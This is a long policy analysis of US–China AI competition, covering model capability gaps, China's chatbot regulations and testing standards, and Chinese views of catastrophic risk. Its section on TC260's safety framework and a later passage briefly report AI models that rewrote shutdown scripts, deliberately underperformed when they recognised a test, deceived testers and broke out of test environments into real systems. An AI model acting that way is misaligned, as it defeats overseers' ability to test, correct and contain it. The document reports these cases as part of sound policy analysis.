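The main conclusion, that China was not poised to surge ahead, has held up. Before October 2026, the State of AI Report recorded that Chinese models had entered the top five on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, but that none had taken and held first place. But the advice to regulate without worrying about China is now weaker, because a rival a few months behind leaves much less room for delay than one three years behind.

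### DeepSeek's two releases

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, which reasons in steps before it answers, the following month. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) reports that observers had until then thought American start-ups were two to three years ahead. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*.

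The releases showed that a Chinese company funded by a hedge fund could come within months of the best American models despite export controls. Sebastian Elbaum, a technologist at the Council on Foreign Relations, explained that a lack of the most powerful Nvidia hardware had pushed DeepSeek's engineers into clever optimisations, including low-level programming to get around limits on how fast data could move. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* credits Moonshot with proving in July 2025 that other companies could repeat DeepSeek's success, followed by Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax.

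OpenAI had shown the same kind of reasoning model four months before R1, so R1 did not put China in the lead. The releases also did not show that a frontier model costs $6 million, a figure that spread widely in January 2025. DeepSeek's technical report gave roughly that sum for the final training run of V3 and stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek's results were poor evidence that chips had stopped mattering, because a company can be short of chips and still do well with the ones it has. DeepSeek started with a stockpile of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem had always been export controls, not money, according to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*.

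Some of the performance may have come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, because the laboratories also publish technical reports describing real innovations that American AI leaders have recognised.

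Information about DeepSeek was public well before January 2025. In May 2023 the Chinese outlet *Anyong Waves* (暗涌Waves) published Liang's first public interview, available in English as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). ChinaTalk translated a second interview in November 2024 and introduced the company as "the Chinese AI lab to watch". Readers of the Chinese technology press therefore had about twenty months' notice, and ChinaTalk readers had about two. A LessWrong commenter later recalled that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3, but this was probably true only of the people the commenter knew.

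People who knew of the company did not necessarily predict its success. In a comment on ChinaTalk, a former guest of the newsletter revisited their October 2023 forecast that China would lag for a while. The guest had speculated that strict rules on model outputs were slowing Chinese companies down, much as Ding, Xiao and Toner had argued.

### The gap in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index Raschka uses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

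Other estimates range from two to eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later assessed a Zhipu model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks open models generally, the strongest of which are now Chinese. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives one of the shortest estimates.

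| Published | Source | What it compared with the frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, on average | About 3 months |
| 2026 | Asia Society | Chinese frontier models | 2 to 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
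| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, on hacking tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI, using tests it had chosen in advance, found it roughly level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

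*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be training, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. That can't fully explain the difference, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges, with an estimated 32 per cent against 71. It may also be harder to catch up on long practical tasks than on exam questions.

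Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a single test can mislead. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the leading American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces. Five days later, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, it did not gain full control of a program in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

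A gap can sound smaller when it is measured in scores rather than time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. On Raschka's index, a gap of 8 per cent corresponds to three months, so a few per cent on another index could easily be a month or more. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

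### Computing power, money and users

According to a later article in Foreign Affairs, American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, a ratio of about seven to one. Ding's hardware scores in 2018 gave a ratio of eight to one, although he counted chip sales and funding instead of working data centres.

Estimates of Chinese spending vary more. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites at least $350 billion in AI capital spending by four American companies in 2025 and less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers. A Bank of America estimate put China's total at $98 billion, so American spending was somewhere between three and a half and nine times China's. The gap was wider for the biggest training runs. xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

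Three factors help explain why such a large advantage in chips produces a lead of only a few months. A follower needs fewer resources than a leader because it knows which methods work and can sometimes learn from the leader's outputs. Chinese laboratories have also become very good at saving computation, for instance by running only the relevant parts of a model for each word. Finally, a company needs chips for much more than training its best model, including running experiments and serving customers, and benchmark scores don't reflect either use.

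Specialists disagree about what tighter chip controls would do. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* thinks that closing the loopholes would let the United States open a years-long lead. Asia Society, by contrast, says that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. But the gap might have shrunk faster without them.

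China is ahead in the use of open models abroad. Its models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and Brookings reports that developers now upload more new models to the site that are based on Chinese models than on American ones. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. In April 2026, Chinese models were four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

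These figures overstate China's share of all AI use. Most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic never go through Hugging Face or OpenRouter, and a free download may earn its maker nothing. But the figures reflect real demand. Early in 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much per word as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on a widely used index. The saving depends on the task. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than a comparable American model.

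Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which the company's chief executive praised as fast and cheap. A company answering guests' questions gains little from a model that is three months more advanced, but a lot from one it can modify and run at low cost. Those three months could matter a great deal to someone trying to break into a well-defended network, who needs the best model available. China can therefore be ahead in supplying models for customer service while it is behind in supplying models for hacking.

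Countries also compete on diffusion, the spread of AI through their own economies. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that analysts pay too much attention to who invents things and too little to who puts them to use. He expected China to do badly at diffusion because its businesses had been slow to adopt earlier digital technologies and it was short of skilled workers. Luong is more impressed by China's factories, where cheap open models can produce industrial data that improves later models. Brookings points to Chinese robotaxis, delivery drones and phones whose assistants can operate apps. These examples don't refute Ding, because a country can have advanced robots while many of its firms barely use software. Judging his forecast fairly would require comparable surveys of ordinary businesses in China and the United States.

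Frontier capability and computing power matter most for the race argument. If the danger is that somebody will build superintelligence first, download counts for older models are little help in predicting who that will be. Downloads matter more if the concern is which country's technology the world will depend on.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Most of the overestimates came from treating one impressive number as a measure of overall AI capability, such as China's volume of data in 2018 or WuDao's parameter count in 2021. The Diplomat claimed in January 2025 that a Chinese model was "now as good as leading U.S. AI models", and Axios made nearly the same mistake about Kimi K3 eighteen months later. Most of these claims appeared soon after a launch, before outsiders had done much testing.

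The underestimates came from treating a gap as permanent or an obstacle as decisive. The clearest example from specialists is the "years, not months" estimate, which rested on good sources and was probably right when they wrote it, but readers could take it for a forecast. Writers on AI risk made bolder versions of the same error. *Why were we wrong about China and AI*, a LessWrong post written after R1 came out, collects several, including the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy's remark that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that the line came from a podcast recorded two years earlier, and that people had since created a race to AGI by talking about one.

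The post's author also overcorrected, telling a commenter that China was "now in the lead", which no broad comparison supported. Several of the predictions on the list were about whether China wanted to race to AGI, and a good model from DeepSeek could not prove those wrong. One of the people quoted pointed out that V3 and R1 had not advanced the state of the art, though they might have lowered the price.

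Early in 2026, someone asked Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Egypt Independent reported that he answered "Below 20 percent" and added that even 20 was very optimistic.

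## What China's algorithm and generative AI rules show about state priorities

China's rules on algorithms and chatbots are firmer evidence of what the state wants than speeches or plans, because they bind the companies that build its best models. Foreign readers still draw opposite conclusions from them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, disagreed, arguing that Beijing's first priority is control for political ends. Either reading is possible because the word *anquan* means both safety and security, but the rules also list what companies have to test for.

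### From news feeds to AI agents

The CAC, usually with other agencies, has regulated one kind of product at a time.

| Rule | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; promote "mainstream" values; protect delivery workers; file the algorithm if the service can sway public opinion |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) | In force January 2023 | Label media that could mislead people; have users get consent before editing someone's face or voice; verify users' identities |
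| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Keep banned content out of public services; use lawful training data; pass a security assessment if the service can sway public opinion |
| Measures on labelling AI content | In force September 2025 | Put a visible label on the content and a hidden one in the file; platforms check uploads |
| National standard for generative AI services | In force November 2025 | Screen training data and test answers for 31 risks |
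| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Improve the ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour |
| Supreme People's Court guidance | Issued September 2026 | Courts apply existing civil law to deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots' false statements |

The 2022 provisions covered news feeds, shopping sites and delivery apps, but they created the filing system that chatbot companies still use. The CAC and two ministries signed the deep-synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These rules covered machine-written text, though China did not yet have a popular chatbot.

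An amendment added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026. The law's article on AI promises state support for research and computing power, and calls for better ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court guidance, which has 24 articles, came out on 7 September. It also mentions new rules on anthropomorphic AI (chatbots that imitate a person). The CAC's December 2025 draft of those rules dealt mostly with emotional dependence and required a human to take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide.

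Enforcement has followed a similar pattern. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to the labelling rules and to new industry-specific rules. The CAC penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations, as Mills (2026) reported in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. App stores now help collect compliance declarations, and in November Apple added a page for developers offering generative AI in mainland China to submit theirs, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

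China still has no general AI law, though a foreign ministry official said in August that the government was speeding up research on one. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a November news digest, describes planned standards covering AI systems from development to deployment but gives no timetable.

### What a company must do before releasing a chatbot

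The central duty in China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is Article 17, which requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general-purpose public chatbot plainly qualifies. A company that builds its product on another firm's approved model usually goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

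The Measures don't explain how to carry out the assessment, so companies turn to TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets out the tests and the contents of the report. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which keeps the same pass marks. The national standard is formally only recommended, but its introduction lists support for filing as one of its purposes.

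Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a Chinese-language text chatbot. It first checks the training data. If more than 5 per cent of a sample from a web forum is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use that forum. It filters everything it collects, then checks at least 4,000 items by hand and at least a tenth of the collection by software. At least 96 per cent of the manual sample and 98 per cent of the software sample must be clean.

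The standard divides the 31 risks into five groups:

- Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to pornography.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination.
- Five are commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are harms to other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

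The company writes at least 2,000 test questions about these risks, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others, and updates them every month. It also writes 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, so the company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid the subject of China.

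The company then draws questions from each set and counts the results. The scores below are invented, but the pass marks are real.

| Test | Pass mark | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions about the 31 risks: acceptable answers | At least 900 | 940 | 965 | 955 |
| 300 questions it should refuse: refusals | At least 285 | 276 | 291 | 286 |
| 300 questions it should answer: refusals | At most 15 | 9 | 24 | 14 |

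The first version answers too many forbidden questions. The engineers make it more cautious, but the second version refuses too many ordinary ones. The third version passes. The range between these two failures is narrow, and the limit on refusals protects users from a chatbot that is too cautious to be useful.

The pass mark is 90 per cent, so a model can pass with forbidden content in one answer in ten. Censorship is stricter than this suggests because the test applies to the model's raw output, before keyword filters remove anything. The company must maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

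Under the 2024 document, the company can assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety assessment and the legal review must sign the report. Failing a requirement does not automatically end the application, because the company may report the failure and describe how it plans to meet the requirement. It then submits the report with its filing. After the launch, the company must employ people to monitor the service, and it must repeat the assessment after important updates.

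DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard used to test their industry's models. CSET, which translated the standard, finds it unclear whether the stricter requirements can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### How the generative AI rules changed in 2023

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final text came out in July. *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the two versions in detail. The law firm Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) describes a further change, concerning users' identities.

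| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services for the public in China | The same, with an explicit exemption for organisations that don't offer their systems to the public (Article 2) |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that can sway opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve it (Article 7) |
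| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
| Illegal answers | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't repeat them | Stop and remove them, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline (Article 14) |
| Users' real identities | Providers must verify them | No requirement |
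| Profiling users from what they type | Forbidden | No ban |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination; fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension; otherwise the penalties in other laws (Article 21) |
| Banned political content | Providers must keep it out | Providers and users must keep it out (Article 4) |
| Foreign services | No specific power to block them | The CAC can have other agencies block them (Article 20) |

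The change on training data probably helped developers most. They train language models on so much web text that nobody could guarantee all of it was accurate. Ding, Xiao and Toner had worried about this draft rule, and the final text removed most of the burden about six weeks after their article appeared.

Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. The draft's largest fine was about $14,000, a trivial sum for Baidu, and Article 21 still exposes companies to larger fines under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. The deep-synthesis rules still require many services to verify their users. Sun and Zeng also think the final text is stricter in letting inspectors demand the training data itself and not just a description. But the inspection article requires companies to explain their data and provide "necessary" support, which leaves room to dispute what they must hand over.

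It is harder to show who pressed for the changes. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, three other technology companies and research institutes tied to the industry ministry as sources of feedback, but say only that this feedback appears to have influenced the revisions. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) interpreted the looser text as acknowledging that China needed to compete for leadership in AI.

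The dates suggest that the softening began inside the CAC. It approved a final version internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after the comment period ended. Premier Li Qiang's public encouragement of China's big technology companies, described in the newsletter Pekingnology, came in July, too late to influence the May text. Six other bodies then signed the Measures, including the planning, science and industry ministries, whose job is to promote technology. They may have softened the text further before July, but nobody has published the version the CAC approved in May.

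### Political control

In the negotiations, regulators made concessions to companies on data, deadlines and fines, but they kept the ban on content that subverts the state or undermines national unity, which now also applies to users. Controlling political content is therefore probably their highest priority.

China's tests for generative AI require a keyword library with at least 200 entries for each risk to "core socialist values" and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. They set no minimum for commercial violations or violations of other people's rights. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

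The China Media Project examined sample test questions that an organisation involved in drafting the standard helped write. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. The project's researcher Alex Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, but added government-sponsored ones and a reminder about social harmony.

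Colville's experiment was small, and the sample questions were a commercial supplement, not part of the standard. The models answered before the national standard took effect, though the 2024 version already contained nearly the same tests. The answers are still good evidence of what companies expect regulators to want.

A rival explanation is that the rules reflect the priorities of the CAC alone. Its job is to police the internet, so it writes rules about content, just as a transport ministry would write rules about self-driving cars. The planning and industry ministries show their priorities in subsidies and targets for adopting AI, which have little to do with censorship. On this view, it is a mistake to rank the whole state's aims from one agency's rules.

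That explanation fits much of what the standard covers, but it fits the events of 2023 less well. The political article stayed in the Measures even though six other agencies signed them, several of which had an interest in faster growth. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that Chinese officials put political control ahead of managing other risks when they decide which chatbots the public can use. They do not necessarily put it ahead of growth, since they have approved hundreds of chatbots.

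The China Media Project is right that a Chinese company's promise of "AI safety" may refer largely to censorship. But a government that censors political dissent can also sincerely fear a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

### The five and a half months before ERNIE Bot's release

Baidu presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023, but only invited testers and business customers could use it until it opened to the general public on 31 August, 168 days later. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public on the day it was announced.

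The delay in ERNIE Bot's full public release suggests that Beijing will hold back a product when it feels at risk, even in a technology it badly wants. In early 2023, ChatGPT was attracting worldwide attention, while ERNIE Bot, China's closest equivalent, had a waiting list. The timing suggests that regulators caused the delay. ERNIE Bot opened to everyone 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, and by 4 September eleven companies had reportedly received approval, according to Sun and Zeng.

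Baidu may have waited because ERNIE Bot still made elementary mistakes in March and a public launch would have required a great deal of computing power. Part of the delay may also have been ordinary bureaucracy rather than a judgement about danger, since officials had no settled rules for chatbots until July. This doesn't explain why so many companies opened their chatbots at once, though, since they can't all have finished their products in the same week.

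Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gives a different account in DigiChina's forum, in which Chinese regulators usually let a new industry grow and then step in quickly once problems become visible and politically important. The current Five-Year Plan calls this "trigger-based regulation", and Zhang thinks officials have taken a similarly tolerant approach to generative AI. If she is right, Beijing is more likely to delay regulation than deployment, and a sudden clampdown is likely only after something has gone wrong.

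The later record fits Zhang's description better. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed their filings with the CAC, so the long wait of 2023 mostly affected the first approvals. But officials required companies to get approval before launching, so they did not simply wait for harm to appear. They seem to have been cautious about public speech from the start and tolerant about most other things.

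Baidu kept improving the model during those months and released a new version, ERNIE 3.5, to its testers in June. This matters even more for the race argument, because the wait delayed the public release without stopping work on the technology. It shows that Beijing can accept a commercial cost for the sake of control, but not that it would ask a laboratory to stop training a more capable model.

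### The safety framework and catastrophic risks

China's most detailed official writing about catastrophic AI risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. *China Daily* reported in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that "the Chinese government" had issued the third version, but the title page names TC260. A reader relying on the newspaper might overestimate the document's authority.

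The framework's first version already contained a loss-of-control scenario in which future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control, according to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) reports that the first version also required developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training.

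Version 2.0 described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before an AI system's attempt to gain power. It also explained the weapons risk more fully, warning that extremists might obtain knowledge of biological or chemical weapons through AI systems that retrieve documents and use them to answer questions. It proposed leaving sensitive material out of the training data and, for loss of control, building in "circuit breakers" and a single control that could stop a system in an extreme situation. Sheehan and Singer call the passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training includes knowledge with dangerous uses.

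These remedies are weak. Leaving weapons data out of training does not help much if a model can look the information up, which is the danger the framework describes. Version 2.0 also warned that criminals could adapt open models for harmful purposes, but the only remedy it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread from such models. This is a notable gap because China's best laboratories publish their models' weights.

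TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) bases more of its warnings on past incidents. It warns that models may gain unauthorised access to systems, deceive their testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports that some models rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, and that others deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. The reports also describe models that escaped their test environments and broke into real outside systems while trying to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control where it goes.

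The same TC260 document calls for research on internationally accepted rules for catastrophic risks and says AI must always remain under human control. But it also describes promoting innovation as "the first priority" (第一要务). This phrase appears within a few pages of the warnings, and an analyst who quotes only one or the other can make TC260 sound reckless or alarmed.

None of the three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance from the US standards agency NIST, but they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster. TC260 took four months to draft a list of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

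The first standards China finished covered labelling AI-generated content, not loss of control. Labels are easier to specify than circuit breakers because engineers already know how to add them. They also serve the CAC's interest in tracing what people post. The order of the standards may therefore reflect technical difficulty as well as political priority.

The testing rules, which determine which chatbots can launch, now contain less about catastrophic risks than they did in 2024. The 2024 version included an instruction for companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and biological and chemical weapons. This instruction came with no test, and the 2025 national standard has no equivalent. Companies do not have to write any test questions about biological weapons, though an examiner could still fail a chatbot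 for explaining how to make a pathogen, perhaps on the grounds that the answer threatens national security or promotes terrorism. The drafters may have thought that such risks belonged in the framework instead.

The same specialists have worked on both kinds of document. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. He is also listed as a drafter of the 2024 testing document, which contains the sentence about machines that deceive and copy themselves. A fairly small group of experts may therefore be responsible for much of the language about catastrophic risks in Chinese technical documents. They have influence, since the CAC keeps publishing what they write, but the leadership does not necessarily share their views.

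Sheehan and Singer judged the framework's audience to be mostly domestic, because TC260 released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, not at the United Nations a week later, and because the first version had led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 also appeared during Cybersecurity Week, in Jinan, which gives their reading some further support. They also considered whether the framework is mainly diplomacy. Each version comes with an English translation, and version 2.0 presents its predecessor as part of China's global governance initiative.

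So far, the guidelines on AI agents come closest to turning these warnings into duties. The CAC and other agencies issued them in May 2026 and listed "operational loss of control" among the risks. Developers have to improve their ability to notice an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These requirements could help with a dangerous system, but they would be just as useful for an office assistant that deletes the wrong files. The guidelines also rank below a formal measure like the one on chatbots.

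Chinese officials and experts are preparing for catastrophic risks by describing them, discussing remedies and starting to write general duties. They have not yet required models to pass a test for any of these dangers before release, though the standards now in preparation could change that. Requiring models to pass tests of whether they resist shutdown or help with biological weapons would be much better evidence of preparation than another version of the framework.

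### Research and military use

The strict rules on chatbots apply to services for the public. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. According to Sun and Zeng, an expert opinion published on the CAC's WeChat account went further and supported organisations supplying such systems to each other.

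This exemption covers much of the activity that worries people who write about AI risk. According to its founder's leaked account, DeepSeek builds its models primarily for its own staff. It could use an unreleased model to speed up its research without the assessment and filing that a public chatbot needs. A dangerous system could escape from a laboratory, or help build a more capable successor, before anyone applied to release it.

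China regulates some research. Trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require outside experts to re-examine some projects after an institution's own committee has approved them. These include work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems for uses that endanger safety or health. A very capable general model might fall into one of these categories, but the measures do not limit how capable it can be. Version 3.0 of the safety framework also has voluntary guidelines for developing models.

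The rules show even less about military AI. The Interim Measures are based partly on the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, which leave the protection of military networks and data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. None of the seven agencies that signed the Measures is military. The armed forces may have strict internal rules for AI or hardly any, and analysts cannot tell which from a chatbot's refusal to discuss topics such as Tiananmen Square.

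## Chinese views of catastrophic AI risk

Chinese technical documents now describe AI systems that deceive their testers and resist shutdown, but no Chinese model has to pass a test for either behavior before release. Some outsiders conclude from such evidence that China ignores the danger of an AI catastrophe, in which case American restraint might leave the riskiest work to the less careful country. Others conclude that China's leaders quietly share the fears of Western researchers. If so, an agreement to slow down may be easier to reach than people who argue for racing assume.

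### The case that China ignores the danger

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China. It points to China's history of industrial accidents as a sign that officials and companies take large risks for growth. It also argues that censorship hides failures, so others can't learn from them and a crisis can grow before anyone admits to it. It adds that the Chinese public is unusually optimistic about AI and puts little pressure on the government to be careful. Bill Drexel of CNAS and Hannah Kelley made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023.

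Accidents that fit are easy to find. The Banqiao dam collapse in 1975 killed at least tens of thousands of people, and the government kept the toll secret for decades. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, killing 40 people, workers buried part of the wreckage at the site within about a day.

China's record is much better in some industries than in others, though. Its airlines had no fatal crashes between August 2010 and March 2022, and this record is credible because airliner crashes are hard to hide. Officially, deaths in workplace accidents fell from about 139,000 in 2002 to about 21,000 in 2023, although anyone who suspects concealment will discount those figures. The Chinese state can evidently run a dangerous technology safely when a strong regulator enforces tested standards, but no country has tested standards for frontier AI yet.

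The point about censorship is the most persuasive of the three. Most of the alarming AI incidents that became public in 2026 involved American companies. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, lists several for *Global Times* readers, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. American models were the most capable, so they may well have caused the most incidents. But the public knows about Anthropic's four cases because Anthropic disclosed them, and a Chinese company would have more to fear from disclosing such cases.

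This supports a narrower claim than the one CNAS makes. An accident at a Chinese laboratory might stay secret longer, which would be very dangerous if the model could spread. Whether a catastrophe is more likely to start there also depends on who has the most powerful models, and Chinese laboratories are still some months behind.

### An insider's view from 2023

In April 2023, a LessWrong user writing from China said that the country had almost no AI safety field (Lao Mein, 2023). The post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, responded to Western readers who took a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein called the guideline a public-relations statement that nobody in China was discussing. Even if it became law, Lao Mein argued, it would only regulate data and training, which would no more show willingness to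 join such a treaty than regulating nuclear power stations shows willingness to give up nuclear weapons.

Lao Mein looked through Chinese AI safety forums and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad repeating Western ideas in English. The only significant organisation was Anyuan (Concordia AI in English), which was trying to recruit people to the field. One group was doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything personally. Lao Mein saw no AI safety field in China after five years of such efforts, and did not expect one to exist in another five.

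One commenter objected that the post had almost no evidence and no links to Chinese sources. Another, who had left China in 2015, said a Chinese magazine had interviewed them about AI safety and that the interview had received more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. A Westerner who had done business in China thought its leaders, many of them trained as engineers, would be more willing than Western politicians to engage with a technical argument about risk.

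The most useful evidence in the thread is Lao Mein's account of talking to coworkers about AI risk. They found the problem interesting and didn't deny it. They said they might change jobs if a company paid them well to work on it, then went back to what they were doing. Lao Mein thought a movement built on altruism and volunteering would fail in China, but that many bright, recently laid-off researchers would join a new field if it offered them a career.

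That diagnosis has proved more accurate than Lao Mein's forecast that China would have no AI safety field until at least 2028. Concordia AI counted roughly 11 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier model safety in the year to May 2024, and roughly 26 a month the following year. Most of the researchers worked at universities and state-backed laboratories, which pay salaries. Concordia wants the field to grow and chooses which papers qualify, so its totals are less informative than the trend. The papers also don't show that companies use their methods, but they do show that the field exists.

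### What the public thinks

Polls confirm that people in China are optimistic about AI.

| Survey | Sample | Question | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2019 | About 150,000 people in 142 countries | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country over the next 20 years? | 59% help, 9% harm | 47% harm in North America |
| Ipsos, late 2021 | About 19,500 adults in 28 countries, online | Do products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks? | 78% agree | 35% in the United States |
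| Ipsos, 2024 | Adults in 32 countries, online | The same | 83% agree | 39% in the United States |

None of these questions is about catastrophe. Someone who likes translation apps and robot vacuums can agree that AI products do more good than harm and still fear superintelligence. Ipsos also warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

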